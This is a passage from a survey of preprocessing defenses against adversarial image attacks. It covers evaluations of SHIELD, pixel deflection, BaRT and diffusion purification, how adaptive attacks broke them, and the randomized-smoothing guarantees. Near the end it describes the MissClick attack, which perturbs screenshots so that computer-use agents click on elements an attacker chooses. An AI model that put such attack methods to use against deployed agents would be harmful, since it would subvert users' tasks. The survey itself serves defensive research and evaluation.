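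These gains are smaller than those claimed for the random defenses, but the attacker knew the complete system. They don't appear to come from obfuscated gradients, since the network also stayed ahead of the standard one under SPSA. The CIFAR-10 attack used only seven steps. With 20 steps, the cropped network's accuracy was 50.3%, and it stayed ahead of standard adversarial training at every number of steps up to 20.

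## Re-evaluations of later preprocessing defenses

The first test of a defense usually comes from its designers. In a re-evaluation, researchers attack the published defense with a stronger method, as happened to the randomized transformations in 2018. Re-evaluators have a reason to keep improving the attack until it works, while designers may stop once the defense holds. If the two tests also differ in attack budget, images or classifier, the drop between their figures has more than one cause.

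*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, published in 2020, re-evaluated thirteen defenses of various kinds and circumvented all of them, although their designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Most of the faults it describes in those evaluations are ordinary, such as running too few attack steps, averaging over too few random draws, using a substitute gradient that points the wrong way, or maximizing a loss that can grow without bringing the image closer to a wrong label.

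### SHIELD and randomized JPEG

An attacker can prepare for JPEG compression at a known quality, so *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) varies the quality within each image. It compresses each 8×8 block at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random. A 299×299 image has about 1,444 blocks, so the number of possible combinations has 870 digits. Four ResNet-50 networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of the four qualities, then vote on the label.

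The table shows the accuracy they reported on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with ε = 4 out of 255 for the last two attacks.

| Defense | No attack | CW-L2 | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 10.29% | 9.78% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23% | 73.92% | 73.88% | 57.86% | 46.66% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.32% | 67.34% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
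| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.85% | 71.88% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

Against CW-L2 and DeepFool, plain JPEG at quality 80 did slightly better than SHIELD. SHIELD did better against larger perturbations, where it beat JPEG at quality 20 by about 3 percentage points and also kept more clean accuracy. All the attacks were computed on the original network, so the attacker had access to neither the compression nor the retrained weights. Das and colleagues discussed BPDA and Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG but tested neither, and they thought it unclear whether the differentiable JPEG would work against SHIELD's extra randomness.

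In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) ran the missing test, using an attack designed to get past SHIELD's rounding, majority vote and randomness. Five of the six researchers had also worked on SHIELD. They handled the rounding with Shin and Song's smooth approximation. The majority vote gave the attack no gradient to follow, because it stays the same until one of the networks changes its label, so they averaged the networks' raw class scores instead.

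They didn't sample random mosaics of blocks at all. They compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities, passed each version to each of the four networks, and averaged the 16 sets of scores:

(1/16) Σ_q Σ_m Z_m(JPEG_q(x′)),

where q runs over the qualities and m over the networks, and Z_m gives the scores of network m. Sixteen terms were enough to defeat a defense with an astronomical number of random outcomes, presumably because a perturbation that survives all four qualities also tends to survive a mixture of them.

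The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 16/255, aimed at the least likely class, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The results depend heavily on what the attacker had:

| Attacker's knowledge | SHIELD's accuracy | Images given the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | |
| Unaware of the defense, attacks a similar network | 38.1% | 0% |
| Knows the defense and its settings, trains four substitute networks | 21.4% | 0% |
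| Has everything, including the weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker with the weights of one of SHIELD's four networks reduced accuracy to 20.33%. Among the attackers without SHIELD's weights, the better informed removed two thirds of its accuracy, although a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that SHIELD fully resists such attackers.

The original tests used a budget of 4/255 for iterative FGSM, so the fall from 65.63% to 1.7% isn't a like-for-like comparison. However, SHIELD was also among the defenses whose accuracy fell below 5% under BPDA in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*.

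Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were easy to fool together because Das and colleagues had retrained them all from the same starting weights, so they trained four new ones from scratch. The average cosine similarity between the weights of two networks fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and the targeted success rate fell from 64.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so the attacker had less control over which wrong label the networks produced, but they still misclassified almost every image.

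Their appendix describes a flaw in the original evaluation. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the public SHIELD code but worked against another implementation with the same networks. The public code cropped each image to its center at test time, a step normally used only in training. SHIELD's designers hadn't noticed that their attacks didn't account for this cropping. When Cornelius turned it off, his images worked against the public code too. Cornelius and colleagues report that the cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's published robustness.

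### Pixel deflection and a trained denoiser

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) proposed corrupting the image slightly and then denoising it. Pixel deflection picks a random pixel, overwrites it with another random pixel from a small square around it, and repeats. The defense changes about 0.1% of the pixels, or roughly 90 in a 299×299 image. Prakash and colleagues found that clean images kept their labels even when it changed ten times as many.

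The defense replaces mostly background pixels, because attacks spread their changes over the whole image while classifiers concentrate on the object. It locates the object with the network's activation maps, which show the regions that support a given class. The top class of an attacked image is probably wrong, but the next few classes usually stay the same, so the defense averages the maps of the top five, halving the weight with each rank. Finally, a wavelet filter shrinks the weak components of the image, which removes noise added by the replacements and perhaps some of the perturbation.

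Prakash and colleagues made their transformation non-differentiable because they knew that attackers can differentiate through a smooth one. They tested it against six kinds of attack but left out PGD, which they said did not scale well to large images. This reason is hard to follow, since PGD is close to the iterative FGSM attack they ran.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD with BPDA against the designers' code. The attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at a budget of 4/255, smaller than the original paper had considered. A targeted version succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the randomized defense gave the attacker's label in at least 9 of 10 runs.

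Pixel deflection is easy to attack with BPDA because its output stays so close to its input that the identity function is a good substitute for it. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* measured how much nine preprocessing methods change an image. Pixel deflection had the smallest L2 change, 0.0147, compared with 0.0405 for SHIELD and 0.2268 for random resizing and padding.

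In the same note, Athalye and Carlini attacked the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a network trained to clean images before they reach an ordinary classifier. HGD is deterministic and differentiable, so they ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the targeted attack succeeded on every image.

HGD's designers described their tests as "white-box" but acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call such attacks oblivious, meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had defined this extremely weak attacker to show that some defenses fail even against it. Many published schemes already withstood oblivious attacks, and a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

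### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. It chooses several transformations at random from ten groups and applies them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the groups include JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes, histogram equalization and denoising. Raff and colleagues hoped that a long random chain of weak transformations would be harder to anticipate than a single one.

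The original evaluation of BaRT was better than most because, besides FGSM and PGD, Raff and colleagues tried BPDA combined with EOT, the attack that had broken total-variance minimization and quilting. They reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of adversarial training, though this ratio reflects the low accuracy of adversarial training as much as the strength of BaRT.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* attributed the result to the original attack, which approximated the transformations in the backward pass so poorly that the defense looked more robust than it was. The re-evaluation used the exact gradient wherever a transformation has one. Swirling and zooming, for example, only move pixels around, so their derivatives are straightforward.

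The same paper then built a defense from random transformations, tuned it to be as robust as possible, and designed a stronger attack against it. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this attack lowered accuracy by 83%, compared with 19% for the usual EOT attack. Adversarial training with the new attack made the defense considerably more robust.

BaRT may retain some robustness to tailored attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts it among the few defenses that do, and cites an accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10 against a customized white-box attack. That is lower than the 47% Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured for adversarial training alone on the same dataset, although the two figures come from different attacks and perhaps different settings.

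### Defenses designed against BPDA and EOT

By 2020, some researchers were designing transformations to break the assumptions of the new attacks. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* looks for a transformation g that changes the image a lot without changing its label, because the simplest form of BPDA relies on g(x) ≈ x. The transformation should also be random, so that no fixed approximation works, and non-differentiable, on the theory that EOT needs a derivative.

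The paper's defense has two stages. The first is feature distillation, a version of JPEG with a quantization table suited to neural networks rather than human eyes. The second is either Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, with a larger frame, or a new operation called random distortion over grids. This operation lays a grid over the image, stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, and crops or pads the result to the original size.

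The researchers attacked an Inception-v3 network on 100 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They always targeted a random label and limited perturbations to a normalized L2 distance of 0.05. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Distillation and resizing | Distillation and grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, up to the limit | 63% | 57% |
| BPDA with EOT, up to the limit | 54% | 58% |
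| EOT through the random stage only, 50 rounds | 20% | 40% |
| EOT through the random stage only, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 8% |

Adding EOT to BPDA made no real difference against the grid distortion. EOT averages out the noise in a gradient estimate, so BPDA's estimate probably has a systematic error that averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose a transformation shifts a row of four pixels one place to the left and moves the first pixel to the end, so that z = (x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁). The classifier's score for the correct label is

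z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄ = x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₁.

The gradient with respect to z is (1, −1, 1, −1). BPDA with the identity uses this as the gradient with respect to x, so an attacker who wants to lower the score adds (−ε, ε, −ε, ε), which raises the score by 4ε. An attacker using the exact gradient with respect to x, (−1, 1, −1, 1), adds (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) and lowers the score by 4ε.

| Gradient used | Perturbation | Change in the correct label's score |
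|---|---|---|
| Identity substitute | (−ε, ε, −ε, ε) | +4ε |
| Exact gradient of the shift | (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) | −4ε |

If a defense shifts an image by a single pixel, approximating the shift with the identity gives a gradient in the wrong direction, but the shift itself is easy to differentiate. The distance between g(x) and x therefore matters only to an attacker who uses the identity approximation. The general form of BPDA needs a differentiable function close to g, and for a geometric distortion the attacker can use the distortion itself.

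The last two rows of the accuracy table come from the paper's own "semi-brute-force" attack, which ignores the compression, runs EOT through the random stage with correct gradients, and checks after each round whether the image also fools the complete system. Against the grid distortion, this attack reached a targeted success rate of 90% after 10,000 rounds. The abstract's claim that the defenses hold the success rate below 7% "for the strongest attacks" is based instead on the result for BPDA with EOT.

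The paper considers the stronger attack impractical because it took almost 20 hours, but Athalye and colleagues do not rule out an attack for being slow. The paper also shows that when feature distillation is run three times, 10,000 rounds of the attack no longer reach a 50% success rate. But this attack does not account for the compression, so it naturally does worse as the compression gets heavier. Feature distillation is still JPEG with a different quantization table, and an attacker could combine a smooth approximation of it with the exact gradient of the distortion. None of the paper's tests includes this combination.

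All of these tests also used targeted attacks. The researchers assumed that the defenses would handle untargeted attacks in the same way, but untargeted attacks are easier for the attacker, so they would have been a harder test of the defenses.

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defense that attacks each picture before classifying it. Starting from a random point near the input, the defense runs PGD against a small external network to move the picture toward the class to which this network assigns the lowest probability. The changes may reach 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, more than six times the 0.031 usually allowed to an attacker. A second network, trained on pictures altered in this way, then assigns the label. Xiao and Zheng report higher robustness than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with less training computation.

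The defense is openly intended to hide adversarial examples, because eliminating them may be impossible. Each PGD step in its transformation takes a sign and clips the result. An attacker using BPDA has to approximate both operations at every step, so the errors add up. BPDA found adversarial examples when the transformation had one or two steps, but hardly any when it had more than four. Measuring the gradient directly also fails, because a slight change in the input either leaves the endpoint of the search unchanged or changes it completely.

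Those arguments explain why the gradient is hard to estimate, but they don't show that adversarial examples become rare as the number of steps grows. Given the contrast between two steps and four, much of the measured robustness likely depends on how well the attacker approximates the gradient. Xiao and Zheng also tested black-box attacks, which is the right kind of check for a system like this.

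### Cleaning with generative models

Other defenses replaced hand-designed filters with a model of what natural images look like. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image and chooses the most probable values it can find within a small distance of the input. Its designers argued that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability, so moving to a more probable image should remove the attack. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

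Song and colleagues, who proposed PixelDefend, had dismissed an attack on the complete system because differentiating through such a long process takes a lot of computation and makes the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues instead approximated the gradients with BPDA, and accuracy fell to 9%.

Defense-GAN works on a similar principle, replacing the input with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defense would pass these on unchanged, so its accuracy would in theory be 0%. The real defense searches for the closest image by gradient descent and often misses it, which disrupted the attack. A second attack using BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy comes from the imperfect search.

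Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, revived the approach. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add enough random noise to the input to mask much of the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. With an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, they reported about 71% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

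Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether AutoAttack suits such a long, random process. They used PGD with EOT and computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the cleaning process. Accuracy for the same defense fell sharply, to about 47%, but unlike JPEG or pixel deflection, the defense kept well over half of its claimed accuracy without any adversarial training. The 47% is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and the amount of computation needed to get gradients through a diffusion model makes it harder than usual to know how much lower the true figure is.

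### The multi-resolution defense of 2024

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, turned each image into a stack of noisy copies at several resolutions, which one network processes together. The system also makes separate predictions from the network's intermediate layers and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any one prediction. This design was meant to force an attacker to fool many resolutions and layers at once. The paper reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Those figures would have rivaled those of the best adversarially trained networks.

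The claim was more persuasive because the perturbations from the researchers' attacks looked to people like the target class. This also happens with adversarially trained networks and suggests that the gradients carry real information.

Within months, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defense's randomness and its rule for combining predictions hid the useful gradients. They got around both with standard adaptive techniques, which reduced accuracy to below 15% on both datasets. A defense can therefore have meaningful-looking gradients and withstand standard attacks that were not adapted to it without being robust.

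### How much robustness comes from adversarial training

Several of these systems do better when the classifier behind the transformation is adversarially trained, so only a comparison with the same classifier alone can show what the transformation adds. Athalye and colleagues made this comparison for PixelDefend and found that the transformation added no robustness. Thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained classifier less robust.

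Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, compared their own trained denoiser, JATP, with the earlier denoisers APE-G, HGD and NRP. They put each one in front of the same adversarially trained network and attacked the two together on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Denoiser | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
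|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% |

All three earlier denoisers left clean accuracy unchanged but made the classifier easier to attack. HGD removed more than four fifths of the classifier's robustness. Zhou and colleagues call this the robustness degradation effect and give two reasons for it. The denoisers were trained on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, not for the combined system. Denoisers are also neural networks and have weaknesses of their own. In one measurement, the attacker used the denoiser to amplify the perturbation, increasing the average L1 distance from the clean image from 7.51 to 18.68. The classifier had learned to resist only much smaller perturbations.

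Zhou and colleagues trained JATP on adversarial examples made against the whole system, which nearly eliminated the harm. In a variant, they trained the denoiser together with a classifier, then placed the denoiser in front of the same adversarially trained network. Accuracy under PGD was 43.89%, 0.6 percentage points higher than without the denoiser.

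## Proofs about random preprocessing

Each re-evaluation tests one defense. Breaking BaRT does not show whether a longer chain of random transformations would resist attack, and a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Mathematical results go a little further. An argument from 2022 explains why random transformations in general tend to stop protecting a classifier as its output becomes less affected by them. A theorem from 2019 guarantees that when the label is chosen by majority vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, no perturbation below a certain size changes it.

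### Why accuracy under the transformation removes the protection

Random transformations lower accuracy, so defenders often retrain the classifier on transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that this repair undoes the defense. Let F be the classifier and t_θ the transformation with random draw θ. Retraining pushes F toward giving an image the same label whatever the draw:

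F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every x.

The paper calls this property invariance. If it holds for every image, including adversarial ones, any adversarial example for F also fools the defended system on every random draw.

The equation compares the defended system with the retrained classifier, not the original one. Retraining could still make F harder to fool, but the transformation would add nothing at test time. Real classifiers are never perfectly invariant to the transformation, so Gao and colleagues studied what happens as invariance increases, using a classifier simple enough to analyze exactly.

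The input is a single number x. Inputs from class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and inputs from class −1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The attacker can move x by up to 1. Without a defense, the best classifier takes the sign of x. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to x. Retraining then moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1, and the system takes a majority vote over many draws of the random number.

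| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added, threshold at 0 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column is what Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy. It rises when the defense is added, then falls back to its starting value as the defender recovers clean accuracy. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is how most other papers define robust accuracy, and it stays constant. The defense raised the third column only by causing mistakes on unattacked inputs, because the column excludes inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. With a smaller attack budget of 0.5, the defense lowers robust accuracy by the usual definition from 69% to 61%.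 That accuracy recovers to 64% with the new threshold and returns to 69% with the vote.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves that, in this setting, the value in the third column strictly decreases as the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one on more inputs. The proof, in the appendix, assumes that the defense only adds a normally distributed number, that retraining only moves the threshold, and that voting comes last and uses many votes. For simplicity, it also fixes the noise variance and the attack budget at 1. Because the proof covers only one number and one threshold, it doesn't establish anything about photographs, so evidence about real defenses has to come from the experiments.

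Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-34 with 96.9% accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They put up to six of BaRT's transformations in front of the model and attacked it with a budget of 8/255, before and after retraining it on transformed images. Retraining brought accuracy on clean images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The pattern was similar for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, where targeted attacks almost never worked before retraining and worked much more often afterward.

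The attack used only one random draw per step, which probably made it weakest before retraining, when the classifier's predictions varied most. Some of the robustness before retraining may therefore be due to a weak attack. This concern doesn't apply to the result after retraining, because the attack succeeded there.

Gao and colleagues also found that many earlier defenses were not random enough to need EOT. Against the cropping defense of Guo and colleagues, an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 99.0% of images, compared with 100% for the original attack, which used 30 draws per step. Against random resizing and padding, an attack with 200 gradient computations matched one with 30,000. Each step draws a new transformation, so a long attack averages over the draws anyway. Averaging within a step helped only against heavier randomness. With Gaussian noise of standard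 deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack with 100 steps of ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), the same researchers exempt only randomized smoothing from their conclusion about attackers with full access.

### Gaussian noise and a vote

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Earlier work had proved looser guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest one possible. They define the smoothed classifier h as

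h(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η adds an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p. Then h returns the same class for every x + δ with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, the value that 90% of standard normal draws stay below. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. (A version of the formula that also uses the probability of the second most likely class can give a larger radius.)

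The noisy copies of x form a cloud centered on x, and the attacker can only shift the center by δ. The theorem has to hold for any f, so the proof considers the worst f that still labels 90% of the original cloud correctly. The 10% it mislabels are the copies farthest out in the direction of δ, where the shift does the most harm. Its decision boundary is therefore a flat surface perpendicular to δ, at a distance of 0.32 from x. Shifting the cloud by 0.2 leaves 68% of the copies on the correct side. Shifting it by 0.32 puts the center on the boundary and leaves exactly half. Any other f with the same p labels at least as many of the shifted copies correctly, so a shift smaller than 0.32 can't change the vote.

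The proof makes no assumption about the attacker, so it covers BPDA, EOT, unlimited queries and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Smoothing also needs a classifier that gives steady answers under its noise, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs on noisy images. Steadier answers mean a larger p and a larger certified radius. This is consistent with the argument about invariance because the certificate doesn't depend on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. In the one-number example, the vote returns exactly the sign of x. If x is 1.5 and σ is 1, then p is 0.933 and the certified radius is 1.5, the true distance to the threshold. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves every two-class linear classifier unchanged and that the certificate measures the robustness it already had. Neural networks have more irregular boundaries. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust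 Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as evening out the jagged parts, which can make the smoothed classifier more robust than the original.

### How small the certified region is

An L-infinity change of 8/255 on a 224×224 color image can have an L2 length of about 12.2, which is 38 times the certified radius of 0.32. If the attacker changes every value equally, that radius covers changes of only about 0.2 levels out of 255, less than the smallest step between values in a stored image. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it covers about 1.5 levels.

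The radius of 0.32 looks less small when compared with the perturbations that L2 attacks produce. In the ImageNet tests of *Feature Squeezing*, DeepFool and CW-L2 perturbations had average lengths of 0.7 to 1.0 on undefended networks, so the radius is a third to a half of that length.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. A radius of 12.2 with p = 0.9 would require a σ of 9.5, which would leave nothing recognizable in an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise certifies only an L2 ball, so researchers have worked on noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes. But *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art results for L-infinity budgets to Gaussian smoothing, with the L2 radius converted by the same kind of arithmetic as above.

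Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound, accepting a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If 90,000 of the copies get the top label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only from 0.320 to 0.316. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can often make the system abstain by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius, which brings the vote near a tie.

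### Why JPEG, median filtering and rounding get no such proof

The proof works because the noise distributions around x and x + δ overlap. Many of the noisy inputs f receives could have come from either image, so the distribution of its outputs can't differ much between the two. The overlap depends only on the length of δ relative to σ, not on f.

JPEG compression, median filtering and rounding are deterministic, so x and x + δ each have a single preprocessed output. If the two outputs are identical, any classifier gives them the same label and the attack fails. If they differ at all, f may label them differently, and nothing limits how often that happens unless f is known to be stable. With 3-bit rounding, the outputs are identical only if no pixel value crosses a rounding threshold, which is true of practically no photograph at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

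To prove robustness, the noise has to spread in every direction in which the attacker can move the image. Random resizing and padding aren't enough, because they can turn x into one set of images and x + δ into another, and the two sets normally have no image in common.

A defender can still use JPEG or a median filter inside a certified system if the noise is added first. The theorem holds for any function f, even a random one, so f can compress each noisy copy before classifying it. If the system rounds the image before adding noise, the certified radius applies to the rounded image, not the original, and rounding may have enlarged the attacker's change.

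### Denoising before the vote

A filter between the noise and the classifier helps only if it raises p. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers for this purpose in 2020, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model instead.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Rescale the result and find the step t of the diffusion process that has the same noise level. If α is the share of the original image's variance that remains at step t, the match is σ² = (1 − α)/α.
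3. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean image in one pass.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.
5. Repeat with new noise and take the vote.

The diffusion model and the classifier together act as f, so the radius formula applies unchanged. Classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one pass than on images put through the full denoising process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds noise, which can only destroy information about the picture. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), several denoising steps keep the same guarantee, but methods that adapt the denoising to the image are hard to analyze rigorously. The diffusion purification of Nie, Guo and colleagues has no such guarantee, since its designers tested it only against existing attacks.

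Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed network to choose the level and to certify that it stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

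| System | L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| The same method with σ fixed at 0.5, in the tests of Sun and colleagues | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

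Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the first three radii, but these are over an earlier method that also varies the noise. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the new method at all three, though it certified no images at radius 2.0, where the new method still certified some. The 2022 system also remains ahead of the new method at radius 0.5, but it falls behind at large radii, certifying 13.1% of images at 3.0 compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

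The main alternative is a Lipschitz network, whose scores provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. It gives a certificate from a single pass, without noise, votes or a chance of error. The best certified accuracy among the earlier networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) uses for comparison is 53.3%, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Carlini and colleagues had certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5, after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images.

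## Preprocessing in working systems and in current tests

Unlike randomized smoothing, a simple filter adds almost nothing to a classifier's running time. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) measured 0.02 milliseconds per image for bit-depth reduction, 0.15 for a Gaussian blur and 0.74 for JPEG compression. The classifiers themselves took between 390 and 844 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

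Many systems also transform their inputs for reasons other than defense. A face-recognition service, for example, crops and shrinks a photograph before comparing it with others. An attacker who doesn't know about that step faces much the same problem as one who doesn't know about a deliberate filter.

### Filters against attacks that ignore them

Software agents that operate a computer rely on models that predict where to click from a screenshot. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, by altering the screenshot within a budget of 16/255. The models write each click coordinate as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click 100 times as far as changing the last digit by one, so the attack gives the leading digits more weight. The attack used the model's weights and ran for 100 steps.

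Ran and Zhao compressed the attacked screenshots as JPEG at quality 75 or blurred them with a 3×3 Gaussian filter. The attack was not designed to account for either step. They measured attack success only on tasks that the model had solved with the unaltered screenshot.

| Model and filter | Accuracy without attack | Click misses the right element | Click lands on the attacker's chosen element |
|---|---|---|---|
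| OS-Atlas, no filter | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, no filter | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Both filters removed most of the attack's effect and nearly all of the attacker's control over where the click landed. Some of the remaining misses probably come from the filters, since JPEG lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unattacked screenshots by 4.95 points, about 6% of the tasks it had solved.

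The altered screenshots were also less effective against a model other than the one they were made to fool. When Ran and Zhao showed UGround the screenshots they had altered to fool OS-Atlas, 17.01% of its clicks missed, about the same rate as when screenshots altered to fool UGround were JPEG-compressed. OS-Atlas missed 38.56% of its clicks on the screenshots made for UGround, a higher rate than on JPEG-compressed screenshots made to fool OS-Atlas itself. Ran and Zhao state that their results don't establish robustness against an attack optimized through the filters.

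Mukta and colleagues also tested only an attacker unaware of the defense. They used FGSM on 500 images that ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 all classified correctly. ResNet50 is a standard large network. The other two are lighter networks designed for small devices, and they convolve each channel separately before mixing the channels. At the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, the best filter restored the right label for 52.2% of the successfully attacked images on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. Mukta and colleagues conclude that filters fail on the lighter networks because of the networks' design.

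The evidence for this is weak. An ε of 0.001 is at most about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, less than the step between the values that an ordinary image file can store. In the EfficientNetB0 results, the measured similarity between original and attacked images also stayed at 4.56 decibels whatever the ε, which corresponds to a typical difference of 59% of the full pixel range. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and leave it out of their comparison of image quality. But if the attacked images were passed to the network on the wrong scale, that would also explain why the attack succeeded on every image at the smallest ε and why no filter helped at any ε.

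They also argue that filters that fail against FGSM, the weakest attack, must fail against every stronger one. That is a reasonable guess for attackers who adapt to the filter. For attackers unaware of the filter, it conflicts with the earlier results, in which JPEG and blur undid iterative attacks more easily than FGSM.

Filters rarely recovered the right label on the lighter networks, so Mukta and colleagues propose using them to detect attacks by comparing the outputs with and without the filter, as *Feature Squeezing* does. They did not test this detector, and their results suggest that on EfficientNetB0 it would flag many clean images and miss most attacked ones. The filters lowered that network's accuracy on clean images by 8 to 45 points, while they report that the attacked images mostly kept their wrong labels.

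### The same filters against an attacker who adapts

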